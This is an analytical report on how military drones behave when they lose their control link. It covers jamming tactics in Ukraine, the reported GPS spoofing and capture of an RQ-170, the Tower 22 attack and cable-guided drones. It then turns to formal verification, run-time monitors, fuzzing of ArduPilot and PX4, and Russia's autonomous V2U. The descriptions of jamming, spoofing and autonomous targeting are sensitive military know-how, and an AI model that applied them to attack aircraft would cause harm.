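Ukrainian soldiers already exploit return behaviour. In *Electronic warfare in Ukraine, explained* (Laichter and Moroziuk, 2026), an officer of the 112th Territorial Defence Brigade with the call sign "Secret" says that some jammed Russian drones fly on, while others turn back to the last place where they had a stable signal. When the unit stops jamming, the drones that turned back head for their targets again. By switching the jammer on and off, the unit can keep a drone circling in one place until its fuel runs out.

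A slower recovery rule would stop the circling but would not save the mission. If the drone kept heading home after the first burst, as ArduPilot's multicopters do, Russia would get it back, but the jammer would need only one burst, instead of many, to stop the mission. A rule that let the drone continue along a stored route would work better, if the drone could navigate.

The same unit caused link loss without jamming by sending drones a false order to reconnect to their operator. The drones dropped the real connection, failed to make a new one and fell to the ground. A lost-link plan would have helped only if the drones could have carried it out on their own.

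A drone that flies straight back to its launch point may also endanger its crew by showing an observer where they are. Watling (2025), in *Emergent Approaches to Combined Arms Manoeuvre in Ukraine*, a study for the British defence institute RUSI, describes how Russian forces systematically hunt Ukrainian drone pilots. A reconnaissance drone team's equipment can weigh 1.5 tonnes, so the team cannot move away quickly. Crews can reduce the danger by setting a return point away from their position, but someone must then travel to fetch the drone.

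### Capture

A return that fails can give the enemy an intact aircraft. In December 2011, Iran displayed an RQ-170 Sentinel, a stealthy American reconnaissance drone, with little visible damage. An Iranian engineer told the *Christian Science Monitor* that Iranian specialists had jammed the control link to force the aircraft onto autopilot, then fed it false GPS positions so that it landed in Iran instead of at its base in Afghanistan. American officials said its operators had lost control because of a malfunction. Neither government has published flight data that would settle how Iran got the aircraft.

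If the Iranian account is right, returning home made the drone vulnerable, because a drone on autopilot steers by its estimated position, even if that estimate is wrong. If the American account is right, the aircraft's safeguards failed to bring it home or destroy it. A designer could respond to either problem by having the drone compare its satellite position with other sensors or adding a way to destroy sensitive parts.

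### Confusion at the home base

When a drone returns without a link, nobody can query it, so the base's defenders have to decide whether it is their own. An enemy drone may get through while they hesitate. Commentators often cite the attack on Tower 22, a US outpost in Jordan, where a drone killed three American soldiers on 28 January 2024. The evidence that the defenders mistook that drone for one of their own has weakened since the first reports.

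A day after the attack, *Drone that killed US troops may have been mistaken for friendly* (Baldor and Madhani, 2024) quoted two unnamed US officials who thought that troops might have mistaken the attacking drone for an American one returning at the same time, and so made no effort to shoot it down. About a week later, the military's initial assessment gave a different explanation. According to an account republished by UAS Vision, US forces had probably not detected the drone, perhaps because it flew so low, and the base had no weapon that could shoot one down.

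The Washington Post (2025) later obtained a heavily redacted copy of the Army's investigation, which was more than 4,500 pages long. At 5:30 a.m., the watch team was following an American drone as it finished a surveillance flight. A minute later, the radar picked up an unknown object approaching from the south, but the team kept watching the landing drone with its powerful camera. Nobody assessed the object as a threat or ordered people to take cover, and the explosion came four minutes after the radar contact. Members of the team told investigators that they had seen only two objects, which they took for birds or thought were too far away to matter.

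The returning drone thus seems to have distracted the defenders rather than led them to mistake the attacker for it. The attackers may have timed the strike to coincide with the landing. Investigators also blamed exhaustion, poor training, unclear authority and radars that could not classify drones. Nothing in these accounts suggests that the American drone had lost its link, so Tower 22 is weak evidence against lost-link return rules. It does show that an ordinary landing can absorb a small team's attention, and an unexpected return by an aircraft that is out of contact could absorb more. Fixed arrival corridors and automatic identification signals would help defenders, though an enemy who learned the corridor could use it too.

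### Can an enemy make itself safe by jamming?

The main military objection to abort rules is that they give an enemy an inexpensive defence. Enemy commanders who know that drones stop attacking when they lose their links can put a jammer beside their headquarters and leave it on. Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, states the objection this way: the enemy will "jam continuously and create sanctuary".

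Experience in Ukraine partly supports the objection. Jajcay writes that first-person-view drones became effectively useless wherever jammers were working. Watling agrees that electronic warfare can keep radio-controlled drones out of part of the battlefield, and describes Ukrainian assault troops jamming heavily to protect themselves as they advance. The officer Secret showed Laichter and Moroziuk maps on which Russian drones began to steer around the brigade's position after it deployed a new jammer. Such detours use fuel and shorten the drones' reach.

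But those drones were mostly useless under jamming because they could not fly or aim without a pilot, and lifting a restriction on attacks would not have changed that. The objection applies to drones that can attack alone but have orders not to, and it applies much less if they may finish approved attacks. Such a drone could still attack a fuel depot with a jammer beside it if the crew approved the target before the drone flew into the interference. The jammer would still protect targets the crew had not yet found, such as a launcher that arrived an hour ago.

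Oktenli replies that the enemy is already attacking sensors, navigation and communications, and that giving a weapon full authority under those conditions does not defeat the attack but "simply converts uncertainty into permission." Oktenli would instead have the weapon fall back on the minimum permissions set for its degraded mode, which still let it do useful work without attacking.

Aborting an attack sacrifices less with some drones than with others. A reconnaissance drone can fly into a jammed area, record the position of a command post and bring that information back. Artillery can then attack, since Watling notes that howitzers and mortars keep working when heavy jamming hampers drones. The jamming has delayed the strike but has not made the area safe. A small attack drone with ten minutes of battery can follow a truck until its power runs out, but it cannot tell anyone where the truck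 is, and it will probably never return. An abort rule for such drones does mean giving up attacks, unless the army finds another way to keep a person involved.

Jamming also harms the side that uses it. Jajcay observed that when Russian jammers were on, Russian drones could not fly there either. Ukrainian units that failed to coordinate their own jamming lost friendly drones to it. Jammers also transmit signals, so an enemy can locate and hit them. According to an investigator interviewed by the Kyiv Independent, Ukraine targeted nearly 80 Russian air defence and electronic warfare systems in March and April 2026. A crew can approve a jammer as a target while its drone is still outside the interference, and a rule about approved targets then allows the drone to complete the attack. Oktenli warns that short bursts of jamming take fewer resources than continuous jamming and are harder to locate.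 The conditions for restoring permission therefore matter as much as those for withdrawing it.

### Keeping the link with a cable

An army can save many of these missions by keeping more links intact. As it flies, a fibre-optic drone unwinds a thin glass cable that carries commands and video in place of radio. Jamming doesn't affect the cable, so a person can watch the target and change the drone's course until impact. The drone can also land beside a road and wait hours for a vehicle to pass, because it has no radio transmitter draining its battery.

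*20% to 70%* (Vivdych, 2026) reports that cable-guided drones now make up 70 per cent of those used by Ukraine's National Guard, up from about 20 per cent. Earlier in the year, the Kyiv Independent described Ukraine as far less reliant on cable than Russia. Both can be true because the National Guard is only one part of Ukraine's forces.

A cable-guided drone can still lose contact, because the cable can snag on an obstacle or may tangle if the drone doubles back or circles. While connected, the drone therefore has to avoid returning or loitering, the two most common responses to link loss. After the cable breaks, it can do either only if it has some means of navigation. Several pilots told Jajcay that they resisted using such drones. Watling adds that the enemy can still find and strike the pilots, who have to stay in one place while flying.

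Price is the other constraint. Jajcay said a drone with 10 kilometres of cable cost about twice as much as a similar radio-controlled one. The Kyiv Independent reports that the price of a 50-kilometre spool has risen from about $300 to about $2,500, which is seven times the price of a cheap radio-controlled drone. Both sides buy most of their cable from China.

Whether cable saves money depends on how often radio links fail. If a radio-controlled drone costs c and a share L of sorties lose their link, each drone that arrives with its link intact costs c / (1 − L). A cable-guided drone that costs 2c and never loses contact is cheaper once L exceeds one half. With a $2,500 spool on a $350 drone, L would have to exceed 88 per cent. Jajcay's 37 per cent is below both thresholds. But this comparison covers only hardware. CSIS estimates that one first-person-view strike takes three to six people,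 so a failed sortie also wastes a team's time and may let the target escape. An army short of trained crews therefore has reason to switch to cable at a much lower rate of link loss than hardware costs alone would justify.

### Relays and other radio links

A relay is a second drone or a ground station that receives the operator's signal and retransmits it at greater strength. A relay drone hovering between the crew and the attack drone can pass the signal over a hill or building that blocks the direct path. Ukrainian forces use both reconnaissance drones and heavy bomber drones to carry or place relays. Because the relay is closer to the attack drone, a jammer needs more power to drown out the signal, though a jammer beside the target may still block it over the last few hundred metres. A relay drone is also another aircraft that can be lost, and if several drones depend on it, they may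 all lose contact together.

Some drones bypass their usual radio link. Molloy describes a growing number that carry Ukrainian SIM cards so that crews can steer them over mobile phone networks. Satellite internet is harder to block, and an analyst told the Kyiv Independent that Starlink, SpaceX's satellite service, is almost impossible to jam. Russian forces have nevertheless effectively lost access to Starlink because somebody cut them off. A commercial link can therefore fail because someone decides to cut off access, as well as through interference, and a lost-link plan has to cover both.

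### Deciding before the link fails

The easiest remedy may be for the crew to make more decisions while it can still communicate with the drone. Meyer and Schulte (2021) studied instructions that people set in advance for use after link loss. Under this conditional delegation, the crew hands over a particular task only if contact fails. A crew might instruct a reconnaissance drone to turn back if it loses contact before crossing a river, but to photograph the bridge and then return if it has already crossed. Neither order lets the drone use force, and together they save missions that would be lost if the drone always returned after losing contact.

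Such instructions can let some drones attack that otherwise would not. In the example of 100 drones, 30 lost their link before anyone had approved a target. If intelligence allowed the crew to approve fixed targets before launch for 10 of those, the rule "finish approved attacks" would yield 80 attacks instead of 70, without any drone selecting its own target. But those approvals would be older when the drones arrived, so the error rate q may rise, though less for a bridge than for a truck.

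An approach that goes further is to encode the commander's intent, a short statement of what an operation is for that helps subordinates adapt when the plan breaks down. The Modern War Institute published an argument in 2025 that unmanned systems will need something similar to continue useful missions when an enemy cuts their communications. The drone would carry a purpose, priorities and boundaries instead of a list of orders. If its purpose were to find out whether the enemy is reinforcing a town, it could switch from watching a road hidden by smoke to watching one it can see.

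That freedom is useful for navigation and reconnaissance, where a bad choice wastes a flight, but it is riskier for attacks. An order such as "Stop the enemy reinforcing the town" does not identify any vehicle, so software that chose strikes based on it would be selecting new targets, even if those strikes served the commander's purpose. Under the 2023 directive, such a drone would normally need senior review as an autonomous weapon. A commander can avoid that by using the stated purpose to guide only where the drone goes and what it films, and limiting its strikes to a separate list of approved targets.

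## How can link-loss behaviour be verified?

A commander who restricts a drone to approved targets has to trust software that nobody can correct once the link is lost. Engineers can check that software by analysing a model of it, which covers every case the model contains, or by running it and recording what it does. Running it is more direct, but test flights are likely to miss very rare faults.

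### A return that did not happen

On 2 August 2010, the US Navy was testing an MQ-8B Fire Scout, an unmanned helicopter, at Patuxent River in Maryland. According to FlightGlobal (2010), the crew lost contact with it about 75 minutes after take-off. The software should have flown the helicopter back to base, but the helicopter flew north-west into the restricted airspace around Washington. A Navy spokesman quoted in CBS News' *Unmanned Aircraft Flies into Restricted Airspace* said it was about 40 miles from the city. The crew switched to another ground control station, regained the link and landed the helicopter at a nearby naval airfield.

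AVweb's *Helicopter Drone Busts Washington Airspace* quotes a Navy commander as saying that the immediate return "did not happen as planned". The Navy blamed a "software anomaly". The Register's *ROBOT KILL-CHOPPER GOES ROGUE above Washington DC!* (2010), drawing on interviews in Aviation Week, reports that the helicopter flew 23 miles off course and that a rear admiral attributed this to a "software logic flaw". A command had apparently arrived just as the lost-link routine was about to start, and the helicopter abandoned the routine. This account of the timing is second-hand, and the Navy statement in FlightGlobal does not mention a command.

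The Navy suspended Fire Scout flights and wrote a software correction, according to Aviation Week's *Fire Scout Grounded After Lost Comms Incident*. The MQ-8B fleet had already flown more than 1,000 hours, which evidently had not been enough to remove the fault.

If the fault did depend on timing, tests could easily have missed it. Suppose a crew sends a command every ten seconds, and the return fails only if a command arrives within one particular fiftieth of a second. One link loss in 500 would then trigger the fault, and testers who cut the link 100 times would have an 82 per cent chance of never seeing it.

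The Fire Scout helicopter's datalink was still a weakness in 2011, when DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, listed the link's reliability among the deficiencies the Navy should correct before fielding the aircraft widely.

### Writing a limit that a computer can check

Before engineers can prove that software obeys a limit, they have to state the limit so precisely that a computer can decide whether a given flight broke it. They can do this in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what happens over time. *Specifying Autonomous System Behaviour* (Sogokon, Yuksek and colleagues, 2023) explains its main symbols: □ means "always", ◇ means "eventually", an arrow means "if … then", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or".

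One limit from earlier sections is that a drone must never attack an unapproved target while its link is lost. Call this the attack rule:

□ (link lost → ¬ attacking an unapproved target)

Another is that within a set time of link loss, say 90 seconds, the drone must begin to return, loiter or land. Call this the response rule:

□ (link lost → ◇[0, 90] (returning ∨ loitering ∨ landing))

The attack rule is what computer scientists call a safety property, a requirement that something bad never happens. A single moment of flight data can prove that the drone broke the rule, and nothing the drone does afterwards can undo the breach.

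Without its 90-second limit, the response rule would be a liveness property, which requires that something good eventually happens. No recording of a flight could then prove a breach, because the drone might still turn for home after the recording ended. With the limit, a drone that is still flying its mission after 91 seconds has broken the rule.

A designer needs both rules. The attack rule alone would let a drone fly on across a border as long as its weapons were locked, and the response rule alone would let it attack anything it passed on its way home.

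Writing the rules this precisely also makes their gaps easier to find. A link counts as lost only after the timeout, so if the timeout is 60 seconds, the attack rule does not restrict the drone during the first minute without contact. The Pentagon's 2012 rule avoided this gap by covering degraded links as well as lost ones.

The response rule has two gaps. It still requires the drone to return if the link comes back after 20 seconds, so the designer should add "or the link is restored" to the list of acceptable outcomes. A drone could also comply by flying towards home for one second in every ninety. To prevent that, the rule has to require a drone that has turned back to keep flying home until it lands or an operator takes over.

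In the European train control system, an emergency brake command stays in force until the train has stopped and the driver has acknowledged the event. A similar rule could keep a weapon's permission to attack withdrawn until an operator gives a new approval. To express this rule in temporal logic, engineers need a weaker version of the standard "until" operator, one that allows the wait to go on indefinitely. The standard operator also requires the awaited event to happen at some point, so a drone whose link never came back would break the rule even if it behaved correctly.

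A designer might want a landing to remain possible from every state the drone can enter. Linear temporal logic, the notation used above, cannot express this because it describes one flight at a time. Computation tree logic, another notation, can express it as AG EF landing, which means that at every moment of every possible flight, at least one continuation leads to a landing. This formula rules out a mode with no exit, but it still holds if the only way out is unlikely.

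Formalising an entire rulebook is impractical. Sogokon and colleagues describe a project that tested a model of an unmanned aircraft against Britain's Rules of the Air, which run to about 15,000 words. The researchers formalised only three short passages, on avoiding head-on collisions, turning left near an aerodrome and getting permission to taxi. Military rules also vary in how easily they can be formalised. An engineer can formalise "a target that an authorised operator has selected", given a list of selected targets, but not "appropriate levels of human judgment".

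### Searching every state

Model checking automatically examines every reachable state of a software model for breaches of a stated rule. It works best for faults that depend on the order of events, as the Fire Scout's fault may have.

Take a simple drone with three modes: flying its mission, carrying out a command and returning. The model also records whether the link is working, whether a command is waiting and whether the software has already responded to the current link failure. The last record stops the drone from restarting its return over and over. The software follows four rules:

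- While the link works, the crew may send a command, which waits until the software is ready for it.
- If the link fails and the software has not yet responded, a timer runs out, the drone starts to return and the software records that it has responded.
- If a command is waiting, the drone carries it out and then resumes its mission.
- When the link comes back, the software clears the record.

Three modes and three yes-or-no facts make 24 possible states. The model checker starts with the drone on its mission, the link working and no command waiting. It applies every rule that could take effect next, records each new state and repeats this until no new states appear. It finds that 16 of the 24 states are reachable.

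This model has no clock, so the checker tests the response rule without its deadline. The rule then requires that whenever the link is down, the drone eventually returns unless the link comes back. The engineers must also specify that a running timer always expires eventually, or the checker will report a useless counterexample in which it never expires. With that assumption, the checker reports the following sequence.

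| Event | Link | Mode | Response recorded? | Command waiting? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The flight begins | Working | Mission | No | No |
| The crew sends a command | Working | Mission | No | Yes |
| The link fails | Down | Mission | No | Yes |
| The timer runs out | Down | Return | Yes | Yes |
| The drone carries out the waiting command | Down | Command | Yes | No |
| The drone finishes the command | Down | Mission | Yes | No |

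In the last row, the drone is flying its mission without a link, and it will never turn back because the software has recorded the link loss as already handled. The drone did start a return, but that does not satisfy the rule, which applies at every moment while the link is down. Each of the software's four rules looks sensible, and the fault appears only if a command is still waiting when the timer runs out. If the software processes the command a moment earlier, the drone returns normally.

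A better repair than deleting waiting commands when the timer runs out is to let the drone carry out the command and then resume its return. Deletion is the obvious repair, and the model would then pass, but the deleted command might have been an order to call off an attack. The engineers can rerun the checker after either change, and for a model of this size the result is immediate.

Each fact added to a model multiplies the number of combinations to check. Twelve faults that may each be present or absent give 4,096 combinations, and adding a timer that counts from 0 to 90 seconds raises that to about 373,000. A computer can search that many, but it cannot list every possible position, speed and gust of wind. Engineers therefore simplify the model, for example by replacing the drone's exact position with "near home" and "far from home".

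Simplifying a model can remove the detail that causes an accident. Ireland, Hoffmann and colleagues (2016), in *A Continuous-Time Model of an Autonomous Aerial Vehicle*, sought a way to check simplified models against more realistic ones. They simulated a quadcopter searching a small laboratory for three objects and carrying them to a drop point, with faults occurring at random. They ran this detailed simulation many times, then used PRISM, a model checker that calculates probabilities, to analyse a much simpler model of the same task. The simulation's average mission time and the chances of certain failures agreed with PRISM's bounds.

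The comparison used both simulation and model checking because thousands of simulated flights can still miss a rare combination of events, while a model checker covers every combination but only in a simplified model of the world. The agreement between the two methods is encouraging, but it applies only to one quadcopter indoors. A model of jamming would be harder to validate, because the enemy chooses when the jamming starts and stops.

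### Deriving the software from the requirements

Engineers use model checkers to find mistakes in logic that a person has designed. In *Failsafe Mechanism Design of Multicopters Based on Supervisory Control Theory*, Quan, Zhao and colleagues (2017) instead had a computer derive the fail-safe logic from written requirements. They argued that autopilot makers design these mechanisms mainly from engineering experience, which leads to contradictions and missing cases.

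They began with 13 safety requirements in ordinary language. The one on link loss requires a flying multicopter to return to base if its inertial sensors, satellite navigation, barometer, compass and propulsion are all healthy, and otherwise to land. Of the 32 possible combinations of healthy and faulty components, 31 lead to a landing. A jammer that blocked satellite navigation as well as the control link would therefore make the drone land wherever it was.

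Quan and colleagues then built a model of everything the multicopter could do, including things it should not do, and translated the requirements into 25 formal specifications. The software combined the model with the specifications and removed every forbidden behaviour. To do this, it could block only events that a controller can prevent, such as a change of flight mode, and had to allow for the rest, such as a failed link or a flat battery.

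| Part of the problem | States | Transitions |
|---|---|---|
| Everything the multicopter can do | 27 | 63 |
| The 25 specifications combined | 133 | 2,219 |
| The finished controller | 784 | 1,554 |

Only eight of the controller's 784 states are modes in which the multicopter can remain, such as hovering, returning or landing. In the rest, the software is partway through its checks. A person could not reliably draw a diagram of that size by hand, so Quan and colleagues converted the controller directly into a lookup table for the autopilot.

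The finished controller must also be non-blocking, meaning that it can reach one of the eight modes from every state. The researchers introduced three mistakes to show how the method exposes them.

In one case, they deleted part of a specification that allowed for the battery readings, and the controller had no next step when such a reading arrived. In another, two specifications sent the multicopter into different modes after the same events. In the last, two reasonable-sounding requirements conflicted. The first let the pilot order a return only if the sensors were healthy and the battery could get the drone home, and the second left out the battery condition. If the sensors were healthy but the battery was too low, the first blocked the return and the second allowed it. The software could not determine which requirement the user intended.

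These were demonstrations, not faults that Quan and colleagues had found in a commercial autopilot. They tested the finished controller only in a flight simulator, in three scenarios that included a lost radio link, and they assumed that the drone's checks of its own health were accurate. When they call the controller "correct", they mean that it satisfies its requirements, not that it can cope with every danger.

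The researchers sometimes had to guess what the requirements meant. One requirement sets conditions for starting the motors but does not specify which mode the multicopter should enter if the conditions are not met, so they inferred what a user would want. For a weapon, someone with authority over the use of force would have to make such choices, because an engineer who fills a gap in the requirements may be deciding when the weapon can fire.

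The method also removes as little behaviour as it can. This suits a delivery drone, which should stay as useful as possible. But if a military specified only the attack rule for an armed drone, the finished controller would allow an attack on an approved target six hours after the crew last saw the target. The controller would enforce an expiry time only if the specification included one.

### Watching the software in flight

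Some software is too complex to prove correct before take-off. A run-time monitor is a small, separately checked program that checks such software as it runs and forces a safe action when the software is about to break a rule. *Towards a New Paradigm of UAV Safety* (Afman, Ciarletta and colleagues, 2018) describes the usual arrangement, in which an advanced controller flies the aircraft and the monitor compares the aircraft's condition with a set of limits. If the aircraft crosses a limit, a switch hands control to a much simpler backup that engineers have certified by conventional methods.

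Civil aviation has a standard for this arrangement, F3269, which the standards organisation ASTM International published in 2017 and revised in 2021. It describes how to surround a complex aircraft function with a monitor, a switch and one or more recovery functions, so that engineers can justify trusting the whole system without proving the complex part. The standard covers the architecture, so a military that used it for weapons would still have to set the limits.

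A monitor could run on the drone that loses its link on the way to an approved truck. Before each stage of the attack, it would check four things: whether the link is working, whether the track is the one the crew approved, whether the approval is still valid and whether the drone is inside the permitted area. If any of these ruled out the attack, the monitor would lock the weapon and turn the drone away. A program this small is well suited to model checking, however complicated the targeting software is.

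The monitor has to act while there is still time to turn away. Neither it nor a human operator can avoid hitting a bus that arrives in the last two or three seconds before impact.

Monitors can also share the faults of the software they watch. If the targeting software wrongly reports that the truck ahead is track 7, and the monitor takes the track number from the same report, both will be wrong. A monitor with its own sensor is safer but adds weight and cost. Frequent false alarms waste attacks and give crews a reason to switch the monitor off.

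The backup should not depend on the faulty software either. For drones that have stopped obeying their operators, Afman and colleagues propose a mechanical device that cuts off part of each propeller, leaving just enough lift for a rough landing but not enough to keep flying. A drone carrying a warhead would first need a way to make the warhead safe.

### Fuzzing the autopilot

Fuzzing tests a program by giving it large numbers of random or unexpected inputs and watching for misbehaviour. For an autopilot, the inputs can be commands, settings or changes in the weather. The tests run in a simulator, so thousands of crashes use only computing time and damage no aircraft.

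RVFuzzer, a tool that Purdue University researchers presented in 2019, tests autopilots by varying their control settings and checking for unstable flight. It found 89 faults in ArduPilot and PX4, 87 of them previously unknown. The autopilots accepted dangerous values, so someone could crash a vehicle or send it off course with one ordinary-looking command to change a setting.

Another Purdue tool, PGFuzz, followed in 2021. The researchers wrote 56 rules for vehicle behaviour in temporal logic with time limits. After each test, the tool measured how close the vehicle had come to breaking a rule and favoured inputs that brought it closer. For the response rule, a similar tool could look for inputs that delay the return. If one combination of settings delays it from 60 seconds to 75, a similar combination may push it past 90. PGFuzz found 156 previously unknown faults in ArduPilot, PX4 and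 a third autopilot, Paparazzi. The autopilots' developers had acknowledged 106 of them when the researchers published their results.

These totals show that widely used autopilots, whose code anyone can inspect, contained many faults that ordinary use had not revealed. The totals cover many kinds of misbehaviour, so they do not measure how often the response to a lost link fails. Closed military software might have fewer faults, because its makers test it more formally, or more, because fewer outsiders examine it.

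Fuzzing runs the actual program, so it can expose coding errors that a simplified model leaves out. However long it runs, it cannot prove that no faults remain. Engineers can use it alongside model checking, which can prove that the design never violates a specified requirement but does not examine the finished code.

### What Pentagon testers have to do

In December 2024, the Pentagon's operational test office issued *DoD Manual 5000.101*, which sets out procedures for testing AI-enabled and autonomous systems. It covers operational tests, which check whether a system works under realistic conditions, and live-fire tests, which examine how well it survives attack and how much damage its weapons do.

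Several of the manual's requirements apply to link loss, although it does not set out a test for it. Testers must combine simulation with live equipment to explore failures and degraded states safely. They must evaluate whether users can predict what a system will do, including when it goes beyond the conditions it was designed for. Test plans must also account for surroundings that could push the system outside its expected limits.

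The manual suggests several methods, including fuzzing and combinatorial testing. Combinatorial testing systematically covers the ways inputs can interact. Suppose a link-loss test has ten conditions that are each either on or off, such as a low battery or a blocked satellite signal. Testing every combination takes 1,024 runs, but six well-chosen runs cover every on/off combination of any two conditions. That makes it practical to find faults that need two conditions at once. This method would not reliably find the fault in the model-checking example, which also depends on the order of events.

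Testing has to continue after a weapon enters service. Programmes need a plan for spotting changes in the design or environment that call for new tests, and testers must support ways to return a fielded system to an earlier version or a safer mode if it does not behave as intended. Restoring an earlier version will usually have to wait until the drone has returned. A drone with no link can enter a safer mode only if its own software detects the problem.

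The manual excludes generative AI and reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error, until testing procedures for them mature. A weapon that used either to decide what to do after losing its link would fall outside the manual's procedures, although Directive 3000.09 would still require realistic testing.

The Department of Defense's *DTE of AS Guidebook* (2025) covers the tests that developers run while building a system. Its methods include run-time assurance (the approach behind run-time monitors) and adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the system fail.

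Burak Oktenli, writing for the Modern War Institute, argues that the Pentagon already requires most parts of a good jamming test, but that one measurement is not yet standard. Oktenli proposes that testers record which actions the weapon's software permits at each moment of an electronic attack, then plot those permissions over time. The plot would show whether the software withdrew permission to attack at the declared point, whether it restored permission too soon, and whether pulses of jamming made it switch back and forth. It could also show whether an approval remained in force after a change of software version that should have cancelled it.

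Suppose a drone must have ten seconds of steady contact before it regains permission to attack. Testers jam its link for half a minute, and the drone attacks nothing. If they recorded only attacks, they would count this as a success. But a plot of the drone's permission over time might show that permission came back three seconds after the jamming stopped, and that the drone held its fire only because no target was in view. With a target in view, the same fault could lead to a strike that the rules forbid.

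The plot is useful only if the record is accurate. The weapon should log the permission at the point where the software releases the weapon, because a log kept by the targeting software might show what that software requested rather than what the weapon would have done. Testers also need to match the log's timestamps to the jammer's clock, since an error of a few seconds could hide an early recovery.

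Liang reports a proposal to cut the operational test office's budget by two-thirds. Jamming trials need test ranges, equipment and people who can interpret the records, so with less money the office would probably have to run fewer trials or rely more on the armed forces' own results.

### Where proof stops

A proof that a drone obeys the attack rule is about labels inside the software. It can show that the drone never attacks an object whose label is missing from the approved list, but not that the object labelled "track 7" is the truck the crew approved. If smoke hides the truck for a few seconds and the software gives the truck's label to a school bus, the drone can attack the bus without breaking the rule as the engineers wrote it.

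Confidence in the label must come from testing the sensors and recognition software, which is much weaker evidence than a proof. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a recognition system makes fewer than one mistake in 1,000 attempts, testers need about 3,000 attempts in a row without a mistake. The result holds only for conditions like those in the test, and an enemy may paint vehicles, set out decoys or make smoke to create different ones.

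Guerin and colleagues faced this problem with the neural network that finds roads for their emergency-landing system. Their monitor estimates how uncertain the network is about each part of the picture, so that the drone can avoid landing where the network may be wrong. The early results were promising, but they were example images rather than measured error rates. A network can also be wrong where its estimated uncertainty is low, especially if someone has designed an object to fool it.

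Designers can make a link-loss rule easier to verify by basing it on facts that are easier to measure. "Attack only within this 200-metre stretch of road, and only for the next three minutes" depends on position and time, and engineers can test the measurement of both more thoroughly than they can test truck recognition. Such a rule limits the damage if the software misidentifies a target, but a bus on that stretch of road could still be attacked. Jamming can also degrade the position estimate.

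The model may be wrong about the drone as well. An engineer might assume that the software receives every sensor reading within a tenth of a second, when a busy processor sometimes takes two seconds. The proof would still be valid for the model, but the commander could learn little from it about the aircraft. Sogokon and colleagues stress that the approach depends on a model that faithfully represents the vehicle and a formula that has the same meaning as the original rule.

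A proof can also stop applying when the configuration changes. If it assumes that a drone is set to return, it does not cover the same drone after an operator has disabled the return. Engineers can treat the setting as unknown and have the model checker try every value. The checker would find that "disabled" breaks the response rule, and the designers could then remove or lock that option. This is practical for a handful of settings, but ArduPilot and PX4 each have hundreds.

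A software update may invalidate earlier verification even if the fail-safe code stays the same, because it may change how the drone tracks targets or reads its battery. If a small monitor enforces the limits, engineers may need to repeat the proof only when the monitor or its inputs change. They would still have to retest the recognition software after each update and confirm that every drone in the field carries the version they checked.

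Verification will become harder if designers adopt the onboard replanning that Nagarajan and colleagues favour. Engineers can list and check the few possible responses of a drone with a fixed lost-link plan, but a drone that replans in flight may produce a route that nobody has examined. Engineers could still prove that a monitor keeps the drone inside a permitted area and its weapon locked, so the crew would know what the drone could not do after losing its link.

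## Do militaries that accept fewer limits gain an advantage?

The case for dropping limits starts with jamming. A drone that finds and attacks targets by itself keeps going when an enemy cuts the link, which would stop a drone that needs its pilot. The first army to field such drones also learns first how they fail in combat, and can correct them while its rivals are still debating rules. If this is right, a military that leaves targeting decisions to people fails to complete some attacks because of jamming, and falls further behind every month as others improve their drones.

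Kateryna Bondar and Matt Mande argue in a July 2026 CSIS paper that militaries that accept fewer limits do gain an advantage. They write that Russia learns from every engagement and keeps improving its V2U drone "unburdened by the ethical or regulatory limits the West has", and that the United States cannot match this pace by deliberating. A Canadian drone analyst known as Roy, quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Russia's new V2U AI drone hunts Ukraine's best weapons*, thinks Russia is "pulling ahead of Ukraine" in drone autonomy.

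American policy already allows an armed drone that loses its link to continue its journey or finish an approved attack, but normally requires senior review before the drone may select new targets. A military with fewer limits would therefore differ from the United States mainly in how freely it let drones choose targets, so evidence about drones that only continue a journey or finish an approved attack cannot settle whether fewer limits give an advantage.

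### What the V2U does without a link

The V2U is a Russian loitering munition with a warhead of up to 3 kilograms and a range of 40 to 60 kilometres. Ukraine's military intelligence agency revealed it in June 2025, and Long War Journal's *Ukrainian intelligence details Russia's new V2U autonomous loitering munition* (2025) cautioned that the claims about it rested on Ukrainian reports. A fuller account, CSIS's *How Russia Is Building a Sovereign Drone Ecosystem for AI-Driven Autonomy*, still relies largely on Ukrainian examinations of captured drones. The V2U carries a small computer from the American company Nvidia, running software trained to spot vehicles, infrastructure and human activity.

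The best evidence that Russia's V2U drone works alone is that those Ukraine intercepted in October and November 2025 had no modem or other means of outside communication. Nobody could have steered them or called them off after launch. V2Us intercepted that June and July had a mobile network modem that worked with a Ukrainian SIM card and let a pilot fly the drone by video, according to *The GUR showed off a new Russian V2U drone with AI*.

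A drone without a modem may have chosen its own target, or it may have flown to a stored position and dived. The main evidence that V2Us choose targets is an incident in May 2025, when seven of them reportedly left their planned route after detecting a concentration of vehicles and civilians, circled, and then attacked together. CSIS interprets this as the group selecting a target. But V2Us intercepted over the next two months still had modems, so a pilot could have ordered the diversion.

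The V2Us also fly in groups of six or seven, and the others take evasive action when air defences bring one down. They may recognise one another by markings painted on their wings, though CSIS acknowledges that this is an inference from photographs and observed behaviour.

Nobody appears to have published a hit rate for the V2U. To calculate one, Ukraine would need to know how many drones Russia launched and each one's intended target. Captured drones are a biased sample because drones that reach their targets usually destroy themselves. Calibre Defence finds the V2U's navigation more interesting than its targeting, which is hard to assess because it is unclear what the software was trained to attack.

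### Continuing the journey

Drones benefit greatly from being able to keep flying without a link, and this ability requires no change to the limits on force. CSIS's *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* describes one example, a guidance kit for first-person-view drones called VGI-9. When interference builds up, the pilot switches on a cruise control that holds the drone's height, speed and direction until it has passed through the jammed area. Portable Russian jammers cover a radius of 200 to 300 metres, so a drone flying at 100 kilometres an hour needs at most about 22 seconds to cross that area.

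Militaries do not need loose rules to build weapons that navigate without satellites, and neither Russia nor Ukraine had to let drones choose targets to do so. American Tomahawk cruise missiles were already matching camera images to stored pictures of the ground in the 1980s, according to AIN's *Автономна далекобійна зброя РФ*, a November 2026 survey of Russian weapons. Russia now has drones and missiles that navigate without satellites, and Ukraine has similar ones. *Ukraine uses more than 10,000 Hornet loitering munitions in Russia strikes* (Rozouvan, 2026) reports that a Russian security source told the state news agency Tass that most Ukrainian drones attacking Russia fly pre-programmed routes by themselves.

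### Finishing an approved attack

The strongest evidence that drones gain from working without a link comes from attacks on targets that a person has already chosen. For its March 2025 study of Ukraine, CSIS interviewed dozens of officials and manufacturers and estimated that onboard guidance makes a strike three to four times more likely to succeed. With that guidance, a unit needs one or two drones per target instead of eight or nine.

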